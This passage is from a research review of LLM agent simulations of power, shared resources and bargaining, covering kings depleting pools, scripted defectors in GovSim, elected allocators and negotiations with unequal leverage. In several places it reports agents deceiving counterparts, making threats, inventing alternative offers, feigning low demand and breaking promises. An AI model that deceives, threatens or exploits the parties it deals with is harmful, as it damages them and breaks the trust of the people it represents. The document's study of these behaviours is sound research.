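The prompts are probably part of the problem. They give the formula for "your payoff this month" and the number of months remaining, but they never instruct the agent to maximise its total over the game. The printed prompts also leave out the rule that a remainder below $12 ends the game, so this king had no way to know that leaving $6 would end it. Leaving $6 would have been a poor choice even without that rule, since $6 grows back to only $12. But the experiment can't show whether the model was unable to plan or was just never asked to. Jung and colleagues found that a one-sentence reminder about long-run totals changed how Qwen3-8B played the prisoner's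 dilemma, and adding a similar sentence here would be a simple test.

Peasants depleted the pool for a different reason. Many o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 peasants argued that an unconstrained king would take whatever they left, so they should take the full $30 while they could. This is correct in a single round with a greedy king, but it was a bad forecast of the o3 kings, who took an average of $12.60 out of about $61 in the first round. The game allowed no communication, so a king could reassure the peasants only by holding back and hoping that some of the pool was left.

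The Llama agents tried to stay within the limit on total extraction. They aimed for $60, which was the right limit for a full pool, but didn't lower that target enough when the pool had shrunk to $30 and the limit was $15.

Borah also tested whether the word "king" affected the results, since models are trained on many stories about greedy kings. He reran the king version, calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". All five GPT-4o-mini runs still collapsed, with the dominant agent taking 98% of the remainder. All five GPT-4o runs still lasted 12 rounds, with the dominant agent taking 30%, the same as before. The titles made no visible difference, at least for these two models.

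### What human kings did

Cox and colleagues recruited 280 people, mostly or entirely undergraduates, at two American universities and put them in 70 anonymous groups of four. Nine groups played the pool game as equals, eight with a boss and 19 with a king. The other 34 played matching versions in which each person began with $10 of private money and could contribute to a group fund that tripled contributions. Every outcome in the pool game has a counterpart in the matching version with the same payoffs, so the two differ only in who owns the money at the start.

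Groups of people left about as much in the pool with a boss as they did as equals, and significantly less with a king than in either case. A boss, who moved last but had the same $30 limit as everyone else, therefore did people little harm in a single round, but badly damaged several of the model societies over 12 rounds.

Human kings took about $48 on average. Cox and colleagues write that they took $18.16, but that is only the amount beyond $30. The number comes from a graph that plots $30 minus the king's extraction, so that the pool game and its twin share a scale, and a king who took $30 would appear at zero. Borah uses $18.16 as the human benchmark, which makes the GPT-4o kings, who took $17.40 in the first round, look almost exactly human.

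The statistics in the same paper support this reading. In the twin game with a boss, bosses contributed $10.62 on average. If kings had taken only $18.16 from the pool, they would have left $11.84 on the same scale, slightly more than the bosses did. But in the regression, kings in the pool game left significantly less than bosses contributed.

Cox and colleagues report that each human peasant left $13.41 of the $30 he or she could have taken, so the pool held about $70 when the king's turn came. Borah gives $13.41 as the total left in the pool, which is impossible because three peasants who each take the maximum still leave $30. Borah's figures for the models also only make sense as amounts per peasant, and reading them that way gives the following comparison for the first round.

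| King | Left by the peasants | Taken by the king | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $61 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17.40 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $25.80 | 35% |
| People | $70 | $48.16 | 69% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $75 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $72.60 | 96% |

In this comparison, o4-mini and Llama come closest to the human share in the role of king. GPT-4o, which was closest to people in the earlier comparison, is much more restrained than they are here, as is o3.

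The comparison is still uneven, because the human kings played only one round, while the models' first round is the one in which restraint is most profitable. The models' last round is a fairer comparison. In that round, the GPT-4o king took about $75, nearly everything its peasants had left, and its written reasoning gave the lack of future regrowth as the reason. The GPT-4o kings were therefore greedier than people in the decision most like the human one, and their earlier restraint looks more like good planning than generosity.

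People in that position were not very generous either. The averages imply that a human king earned about $21.60 and each peasant about $11. The peasants' restraint does not seem to have helped them, since the amount they left had no significant effect on what second movers did after controlling for the version of the game.

The source of the money did matter. In the twin game with a king, peasants contributed $15.84 each, not significantly different from the $13.41 they left in the pool game. Yet kings took an average of 63 cents in the twin game, against $18.16 on the same scale in the pool game. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. In their account, the king responds with some kindness to a contribution from private money because it is a gift, and less kindly to even a modest withdrawal from a common pool because it leaves him worse off than he was at the start. Borah did not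 include the twin versions in SovSim, so it remains unknown whether a language model in control of a resource would also take less from those who had contributed to it.

Among people, repeated play does not seem to remove the harm from unequal power. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) had groups play repeatedly with a last mover who had better information and could take what the others had provided or left alone. Unequal power still lowered the group's earnings, most of all when players drew on a common fund. First movers also earned less than the last mover in that version, but not in the version with private contributions. This is a closer human counterpart to SovSim than the single-round experiment, but it repeats a linear public-good game and has no stock that one bad round can destroy for good. The risk of destroying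 that stock is what makes early seizure so harmful to a SovSim king.

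## Threats and control of distribution in simulated communities

In SovSim, the king holds power because the rules grant it. In other simulations, every agent starts with the same rights, and one later gains control by threatening the others or winning the right to distribute what they all need. When researchers script the exploiter, the result shows how vulnerable the other agents are, but only unscripted simulations can test what agents would do without a script.

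### A lake shared by equals

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, the simulation that many later studies adapt. In its fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. In each monthly round, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. As in SovSim, the remaining fish then double, up to the limit, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. A group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

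GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models in the original tests, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Piatti and colleagues then let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and catches became much less equal. In one published run, however, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and the others persuaded it to take less. It could still change course because its selfish goal didn't commit it to a fixed plan.

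### Six scripted defectors

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) put four agents in GovSim and gave one of them a script for one of six kinds of uncooperative behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five candidate plans, each setting the agent's catch and message for every month. The model discarded plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the behaviour, and scored the rest on payoff, persuasiveness, fidelity to the behaviour and how hard they would be to detect. It then revised the winning plan after each month of play. Human readers recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample runs.

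The table lists the behaviours from least to most damaging to the fishery's survival, in groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents.

| Behaviour | What the scripted agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Takes far more once another agent exceeds a limit | Longest survival, since the script waits for a violation |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to break the promise | Second-longest survival |
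| Panic buying | Takes extra early, for fear that others will | Moderate survival, substantial over-use |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to destroy the stock | Slightly shorter survival, substantial over-use |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes as much as it can every month | Rapid collapse, very high over-use |
| First-mover advantage | Claims a large amount early, leaving the others worse choices | Fastest collapse, very high over-use |

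Kulshreshtha and colleagues also compared six models, averaging over all the behaviours. Over-use here is the percentage of catches above the sustainable limit.

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one defector | Over-use, all cooperative | Over-use, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
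| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models reliably preserved the resource without a defector. The other groups were already failing, so the defector's effect on them is harder to interpret.

The threat agent announces that it will catch 25 tons every month and that it will take everything if anyone objects. Its prompt instructs it to treat the demand as non-negotiable and to follow through. With this agent present, the fishery's "system health" score fell from 100 to 20. In two equivalent scenarios, the score fell from 96.1 to 14.5 for grazing and from 89.9 to 13.3 for pollution.

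These scores exaggerate the damage. They average five measures (survival time, survival rate, catch, equality and restraint), but the published figures fit the formula only if the worse group automatically gets zero for equality and restraint. No GPT-4.1-mini group with a defector lasted the full year, so the survival rate is zero too. If the threat result uses the same scaling, a score of 20 means that survival time and catch averaged about half their cooperative levels rather than a fifth.

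Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not analyse how the other agents replied to the threat, but GovSim's doubling rule allows a partial answer. If the threatener takes 25 tons, the other three can take 8 each and keep the lake full. In the cooperative groups they had taken 10 each, so giving in would have cost them only 2 tons a month. If they carried on taking 10, the stock would fall from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and the group would empty the lake in the fourth month. Since the fishery always collapsed, either the others did not cut back enough or an objection set off the threat. (An illustration in the paper puts the safe total at 40 tons instead of 50, which would leave the others only 5 each.)

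A threat is hard to hide because it works only if its target hears it. A separate model that read the conversations easily identified threatening and greedy agents, but missed most deception and panic buying. Identifying the culprit would not have helped the victims much, because they cannot fine or expel anyone in GovSim.

### When the threat is credible

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) defines a threat as a promise to do something harmful that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. For example, Alice tells Bob to leave a local market or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Such a threat may be a bluff, because if Bob refuses, Alice can carry it out only by wasting $100.

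The threatener at the lake has the same problem. Suppose that when it empties the lake, the other three agents still get their usual 10 tons each that month and the threatener gets the remaining 70.

| What happens over 12 months | Threatener's catch | Each other agent's catch |
|---|---|---|
| The others give in and take 8 tons a month | 300 | 96 |
| The threatener backs down and everyone takes 10 a month | 120 | 120 |
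| The threatener empties the lake in month 1 | 70 | 10 |

A threatener that carries out the threat in the first month catches 50 tons less in total than if it had backed down. Like SovSim's king, it does better to wait until the final month, when it would gain by taking everything whether or not anyone had objected. A threatener that cared only about its total catch would therefore never carry out the threat as a punishment, and agents who were sure of this could ignore the threat.

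The threat can work even if the other agents think it is probably empty. Each of them loses 24 tons over the year by giving in, but would lose 110 if the threat were carried out at once. Refusing is therefore the better choice only if they think the chance of this is below 24/110, or about 22%. By the equal-split benchmark, a threatener that gets its way exploits the others.

Commitment makes such a threat credible. The scripted agent is committed because its instructions tell it to follow through whatever the consequences, much as Press and Dyson's extortioner sticks to its rule. But the other agents can't read its prompt, so they must judge its commitment from its messages and catches. The scripted agent also can't build a reputation by carrying out the threat, because carrying it out even once destroys the fishery. A threat of smaller, repeatable damage would be easier to demonstrate.

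Language models may not judge the credibility of threats well. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models of the time, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. One such pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target complied. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible responses. The models were old, so current ones may behave differently. But an agent that yields to threats that can't hurt it is easy to exploit, even for an agent with no real control over its payoff.

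### An elected agent that assigns the work

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied control that agents could win by election, and gave none of the agents a social or economic strategy. They ran 24 simulated worlds, half with GPT agents and half with DeepSeek agents. Each world had six initially identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and shut down permanently when it ran out. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each group received three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could exchange messages, vote, stand for office and give each other energy.

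The main comparison used twelve worlds. In six of them, the winner of the election assigned the day's puzzles and so controlled the others' access to income, like a sole supplier in a market. In the other six, agents held the same elections, but the program assigned the puzzles at random, so the winner had no such control.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. They calculated it for the number of puzzles assigned so far and for current energy, then averaged the two over all days. This average was 0.085 higher when the winner controlled the puzzles (0.122 higher in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds). The result just met the preset threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.025).

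All the agents had the same goals and starting energy, so the extra inequality came from the right to allocate. Nearly all of it was in energy, where inequality rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for the number of puzzles assigned. Winners with real control also gave themselves more of the work.

It is less clear that the allocators exploited anyone. The figurehead worlds, where all agents had equal powers, serve as a benchmark, and by some measures the other agents fared better under an allocator. The longest period that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average, and puzzles went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days. On 13% of days, allocators favoured agents who had already received more work, slightly less often than random assignment did. By this benchmark, allocators exploited the other agents only if those agents ended up with less energy than they would have had under a figurehead,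 and Zhang and Shang do not report whether they did.

These economies were also very poor. Across the 12 worlds, agents solved only 62 puzzles, about five per world, and survived for 11 days on average. An agent that did nothing could have lasted 12 days on its starting energy. A few solved puzzles could therefore account for much of the inequality, and a more productive group might develop quite differently.

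A leader can help a group without controlling allocation. In the GovSim variant from *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, elected leaders proposed a policy, but each agent chose its own catch. Elected leadership raised welfare scores by 55% and survival time by 129%.

### Loans, promises and votes

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, where agents talked and elected leaders but never gave each other energy. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 energy transfers, averaging 1.6 units. Thirty-four went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. In 18 cases, agents described a transfer as a debt and the borrower returned energy within a day.

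Candidates made ten promises of work in the allocator worlds, where the winner could deliver it, and none in the figurehead worlds, where the winner could not. They kept four and clearly broke one. Three times, an agent voted for a candidate because of a promised puzzle, the candidate won, and the agent received the puzzle.

In the published example of a broken promise, a candidate offered another agent one of the three puzzles and first choice of category in return for its vote. The candidate won but assigned the puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". It had not kept a puzzle for itself, so it did not obviously gain from breaking the promise.

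Different models used the same rules in different ways, so loans and promises were not successive stages of one developing economy. In four allocator worlds that served as a reference for later tests, the published totals imply that GPT agents made all 12 loans and at least 39 of the 41 transfers, while DeepSeek agents made at least seven of the nine promises and both exchanges of votes for work.

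In one later test, agents in four worlds could still see their energy balances but no longer shut down when they ran out. Transfers fell to just one across all four worlds, but agents kept competing for control of the puzzles even though the work no longer affected their survival. Candidates made 36 promises of work and kept nine. Allocators favoured agents with more past work on half of all days, and the longest exclusion averaged almost eight days. Some of these figures rose simply because the agents lived for all 25 days and had more time to make promises and exclude each other.

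*The Energy Society* (2026) reports a smaller example of unscripted self-interest. Its agents also stop operating when their budget runs out, in this case a budget for generating text. When they competed individually, they sometimes used recommendations to serve their own interests.

### Control over who stays

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could change catch limits, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch eventually fell to 28 units, exactly enough for four of the five agents.

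Agents could propose expelling one another, but expulsion was not scripted. Across all versions, laws that would expel a named agent made up 17% of 2,171 proposals, behind catch limits (47%) and welfare measures (30%), but only 1.6% of these expulsion laws passed. Some agents wrote a general rule for expulsion and then learned from a test run whom it would remove. In seven of the eight models, agents supported their own rule more often when it would remove someone else than when it would remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their rule 85% of the time when it would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove them.

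Voting stopped most of these laws. In the harshest version, 3.4% of proposed expulsion laws passed by majority vote, but every proposed expulsion law took effect when one agent could enact laws alone. The share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Expelling an agent in these conditions is not necessarily exploitation, since a catch that can feed four agents would leave one of five to starve. When Rehm gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units, the agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. In a separate test that held the law fixed, changing one sentence in the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because what the agents did depended so heavily on their circumstances and the prompt, even unscripted behaviour is weak evidence of a stable disposition to exploit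 or spare others.

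## Bargaining with unequal alternatives, patience and information

Even a bargainer that can't seize or destroy anything can have an advantage if it has another offer, loses less by waiting, or knows the most that the other side would pay. Unlike SovSim's king, it needs the other side's consent, so it has to turn its advantage into offers that the other side will accept. Language model agents often fail to do this.

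### How each advantage should move the price

Under the Nash split, raising one party's outside option by $1 raises that party's payoff by 50 cents. But the option may have no effect if the party would never leave the negotiation to take it.

Patience matters when delay is costly. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one of them accepts. Each player has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and a dollar received one round later is worth δ dollars to that player now. As *Information Bargaining* (2025) sets out, rational players agree in the first round, and the first proposer's share is

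x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ belongs to the first proposer and δ₂ to the other player.

Suppose a buyer with a δ of 0.9 and a seller with a δ of 0.4 divide $100, and the buyer proposes first. The formula gives the buyer 0.6/0.64 of the money, or $93.75, and the seller $6.25. If the seller refused, it would make the next offer and would have to give the buyer $84.38, which is 90% of $93.75, because the buyer could otherwise refuse and get $93.75 one round later. The seller would keep $15.62, but at a δ of 0.4 that is worth only $6.25 now, so it gains nothing by refusing.

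If the seller proposed first, the buyer would still get $84.38. If the two swapped discount factors and the buyer proposed first, the buyer would get only $15.63. Patience therefore matters much more than who proposes first. Patience also seems to help people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

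Information helps a bargainer decide how far to push. A seller with costs of $40 might face a buyer who would pay up to $120. Asking $119 is risky if the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, but much safer if it does. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed side can in theory take most of the surplus by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or by delaying to signal that it won't settle for less. When each side has a private limit, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through, so we should expect some negotiations to fail.

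### Leverage described in words

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested leverage in the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so the surplus was $10,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides. The human data came from an earlier experiment with the same house and limits.

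In the neutral version, people settled at a median price of $230,000, which split the surplus evenly. When the models negotiated in ordinary language, their median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, which gave the buyer between 65% and 100% of the surplus.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to create six scenarios. In four, one side was strong or weak and the other was neutral. In the other two, both sides were strong or both were weak. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no need to hurry, while a weak seller wanted to sell no matter what, during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, a spouse who was impatient to move, and no other house to consider.

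To measure how agents conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the turn number, d is the level around which the offers centre, b is half the distance they can move, a sets how fast they move, and c sets when they move fastest. The researchers treated d as the agent's opening position, or anchor. They multiplied rescaled versions of a and b to get "burstiness", the speed of the fastest concessions. They calculated rigidity as 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. A value near 1 means the agent conceded only in one short burst, and a value near 0 means it conceded steadily.

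These measures are rough, because the centre of a curve is not its starting point and the neutral negotiations lasted only five or six turns, which gives few offers for fitting a curve with four parameters. Even so, leverage seems to have had little effect on the anchors. Weak sellers using the two GPT-4.1 models still anchored at about $235,000, the most any buyer could pay.

Models also tended to concede faster when they were strong than when they were weak. As a buyer, o4-mini had its highest burstiness, about 0.58, when it was strong. Only GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54). When the researchers removed the description of the house and recent local sales, GPT-4.1-nano became less rigid when strong (0.24) than when weak (0.74).

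The median prices are firmer evidence. These are from negotiations in ordinary language, with the description of the house included:

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
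| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Both strong | $230,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Both weak | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

GPT-4o-mini's price was the same in every scenario, and GPT-4.1-nano's barely changed. With o4-mini, a seller in a strong bargaining position got $8,700 less than one in a weak position. GPT-4.1-mini came closest to using leverage, since its strong buyers paid $3,800 less than its weak buyers. But without the description of the house, it settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. Including the description therefore changed its price by $5,000 to $8,800, more than any change in bargaining position did.

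Ignoring leverage may not have been a mistake here. The formal model in *PieArena* (2026), a test of language agents in realistic negotiations, gives each party's outside option a definite value, which an acceptable deal must exceed. Shah and colleagues changed the story but not the limits of $225,000 and $235,000, and neither side lost anything by waiting, so the Nash split is $230,000 in all six scenarios. Prices that so often sat at one end of the range, or moved in the wrong direction, are harder to defend.

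The human comparison also covers only the neutral version, so it can't show that people would have used the leverage better. People in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment did respond to unequal outside options, but those options were real payments.

Some agents claimed leverage they did not have. In the neutral version, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

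One side can also gain leverage from money the other has already spent. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a seller can pay to adapt a product for a buyer before they settle the price. Once the money is spent, the seller may do better to accept a price below that cost than to make no sale, and the buyer can use this to pay less. Economists call this hold-up. The contract allowed the buyer to purchase at a fixed price but did not require it, and according to the title, this did not prevent hold-up. The payoffs themselves put this seller in a worse position, which was not true of the weak seller of the house.

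### Patience stated as a number

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) model patience by giving each agent a discount factor that shrinks its profit with every round of bargaining. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60 each. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Both agents see both discount factors in the prompt. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the experiment does not test leverage from alternatives.

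Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before counting delay, captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational agents. An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.9 keeps 81% of its profit if it agrees in round 3, while one with a δ of 0.4 keeps 16%. The pairs lost between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus to delay.

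| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Rounds | Surplus captured before delay | Surplus captured after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% |

The agents settled sooner when one of them was impatient, but not soon enough to offset the larger loss from each round. These losses depend on the formula in the prompt. A round between two language models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu present the losses as a stress test, not an estimate of what a company would lose.

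Patience also affected how the agents split the surplus. The buyer took 70.9% on average when it was the more patient side (0.9 against 0.4) and 40.2% when the seller was. Under the rational benchmark, the buyer would take about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. Patience therefore shifted the agents' split by about 31 percentage points, roughly two-fifths of the 78 points the benchmark predicts. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the benchmark does.

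Whether the patient side exploited the other depends on the benchmark. A patient seller took almost 60% of the surplus, more than an equal split but much less than the 87% its position would justify in theory.

Patience was the strongest of the four factors Liang and Xu compared, but it explained only 13.8% of the variation in buyers' shares. The other three were the level of demand, who proposed first, and how advanced the model was. All four together explained 15.4%, so when Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variance, they mean 90% of that 15.4%. The comparison left out which company made the model, although buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

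A company can also tell its agent to act as if the company were more or less patient than it is. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt gave it as 0.9. The other agent received the false figure as fact, so had no reason to doubt it.

With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average when the prompt understated the buyer's patience. This may be because impatient agents settled sooner and lost less to delay. Liang and Xu did not test cases where each side has to guess the other's patience, as is common in real negotiations.

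### Knowing the most a buyer would pay

The buyers in that experiment also had private information about their demand. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending that it is low, because the seller may then accept a smaller payment. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning and found this tactic at an average rate of 13.8% among high-demand buyers and 1.3% among low-demand ones. Buyers used it least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they should use it most.

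Huang and colleagues instead gave one side information about the other. A supplier knew its own cost c, and a purchaser knew the maximum it would pay, m. Both named a price in each of up to ten rounds, with the supplier going first, and the deal closed when the prices matched. The supplier had one of four levels of information:

| Level | What the supplier knew besides its own cost |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing more |
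| Weak advantage | A vague hint that the purchaser's need was urgent |
| Moderate advantage | Confirmation that the need was urgent and that there was no other supplier |
| High advantage | All of this, plus the purchaser's exact maximum |

Huang and colleagues measured exploitation with the index

I = (p − c)/(m − c),

where p is the agreed price. The index is the supplier's share of the surplus, so 0.5 is an equal split. They used two sets of limits, both with a surplus of $80. The highest index was 0.56 when c was $40 and m was $120, and 0.68 when c was $70 and m was $150. The supplier had the high advantage in both cases. These figures correspond to prices of about $85 and $124, compared with $80 and $110 for an equal split.

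By the equal-split benchmark, the suppliers exploited the purchasers. But they knew a desperate purchaser's exact limit and still left the purchaser 32–44% of the surplus. A supplier that successfully held out for $1 below the limit would have scored almost 0.99.

More information did not always help. A weak hint lowered the index slightly with the first set of limits and raised it with the second. With the moderate advantage and the second set, almost no negotiations ended in agreement. A supplier that knows the purchaser has no alternative, but doesn't know the purchaser's limit, may ask for too much.

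There were only three runs in each condition, so some of this unevenness could be chance. The index also covers only deals below the purchaser's maximum, which would leave out any supplier that took the entire surplus. The high advantage combines an urgent need, the lack of an alternative and a known limit. The single-good game in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) isolates the effect of a known limit better, because it can reveal one agent's exact limit to the other without telling the first agent or changing anything else.

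The suppliers' gains may owe as much to the purchasers' desperation as to the suppliers' information, because knowing the other side's limit did not help in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study of grocery haggling.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A bargainer can also know what the other side cares about. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents run on Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms. An informed agent also received a list that ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

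Such a list should be valuable. For example, a seller that learns the buyer badly wants a long warranty can offer one in return for a higher price. The informed agents were explicitly prompted to bargain this way, demanding something in exchange for every concession, giving the other side just enough to accept, and keeping the rest of the surplus.

The table shows each side's average score, where 0 is the worst deal it could accept and 1 is its ideal deal. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

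| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, which is too large to be chance, and lowered the seller's by 0.044, which could be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These averages appear to cover completed deals only. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing the Qwen seller barely changes the buyer's score and lowers the seller's further, because more negotiations failed when the seller was informed.

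The agents took in the information they were given. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and found that by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about the seller's main priorities more than 70% of the time. Sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. The test was easy, since the prompt had already given the agents the answers.

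Sellers mainly used their knowledge of the buyer's priorities to decide what to give away. They tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, and they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities when they did. When the two sides wanted different options, such as a different model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

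The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. In another test, both agents had to write down a trade before each offer, stating what they would give and what they would ask for in return. When both sides were informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller replied with a package that reversed the trade-in, so the proposals did not build toward a deal even though each was reasonable by itself.

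### Which advantages become gains

Agents with an advantage gained most clearly when it applied directly to the price and the weaker side knew about it. Both agents in the supply-chain negotiations knew who was impatient, and Huang's purchasers knew that they were desperate, but the car buyers did not know that the seller had seen their priorities. Some of the stronger side's gains may therefore come from the weaker side conceding without much pressure. Telling only one agent about a difference in patience would help test this.

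The kind of reasoning required also matters, since an agent can respond to a known limit or a low discount factor by asking for more. Using a list of priorities takes a series of linked trades, which the car sellers could not manage even when instructed to. Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work by Yuan Deng and colleagues in which language models exploited unequal information when price was the only issue.

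The instructions also gave agents competing goals. The car sellers' prompts instructed them to keep as much of the surplus as possible, but also emphasized that making a deal was important. Huang's suppliers had to seek both the highest feasible price and a successful deal. An agent that gives more weight to reaching a deal will tend to concede, even if it has an advantage.

The models Shah and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their failure to use leverage may be weak evidence about current agents. Liang and Xu tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and these also used only part of the advantage patience gave them.

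A subordinate agent can't count on such restraint. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer on profit alone, and it learned to take most of the surplus without a better alternative or any new information about the seller's limit.

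## Stronger negotiators against weaker ones

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on profit got its results by bargaining well. A general-purpose model can have a similar advantage without special training if it is more capable than the model on the other side. The advantage comes from skill, not control over resources. Both agents can make offers, refuse them and leave, and neither owns anything the other must have, so neither is a dominant agent like a king or a sole supplier.

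Skill can still have much the same effect as control. The right to refuse protects an agent only if it can tell which offers to refuse. A weak negotiator may accept poor terms that it was free to reject, and the person it represents may not be there to step in. Unlike a peasant in SovSim, though, the weaker side can remedy this by switching to a better model.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how unequal models affect trade in real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and the answers went into the agents' prompts. The agents then traded for a week on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting the people they represented.

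Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods. They learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four.

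For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are statistically significant, and each is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. These estimates could be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

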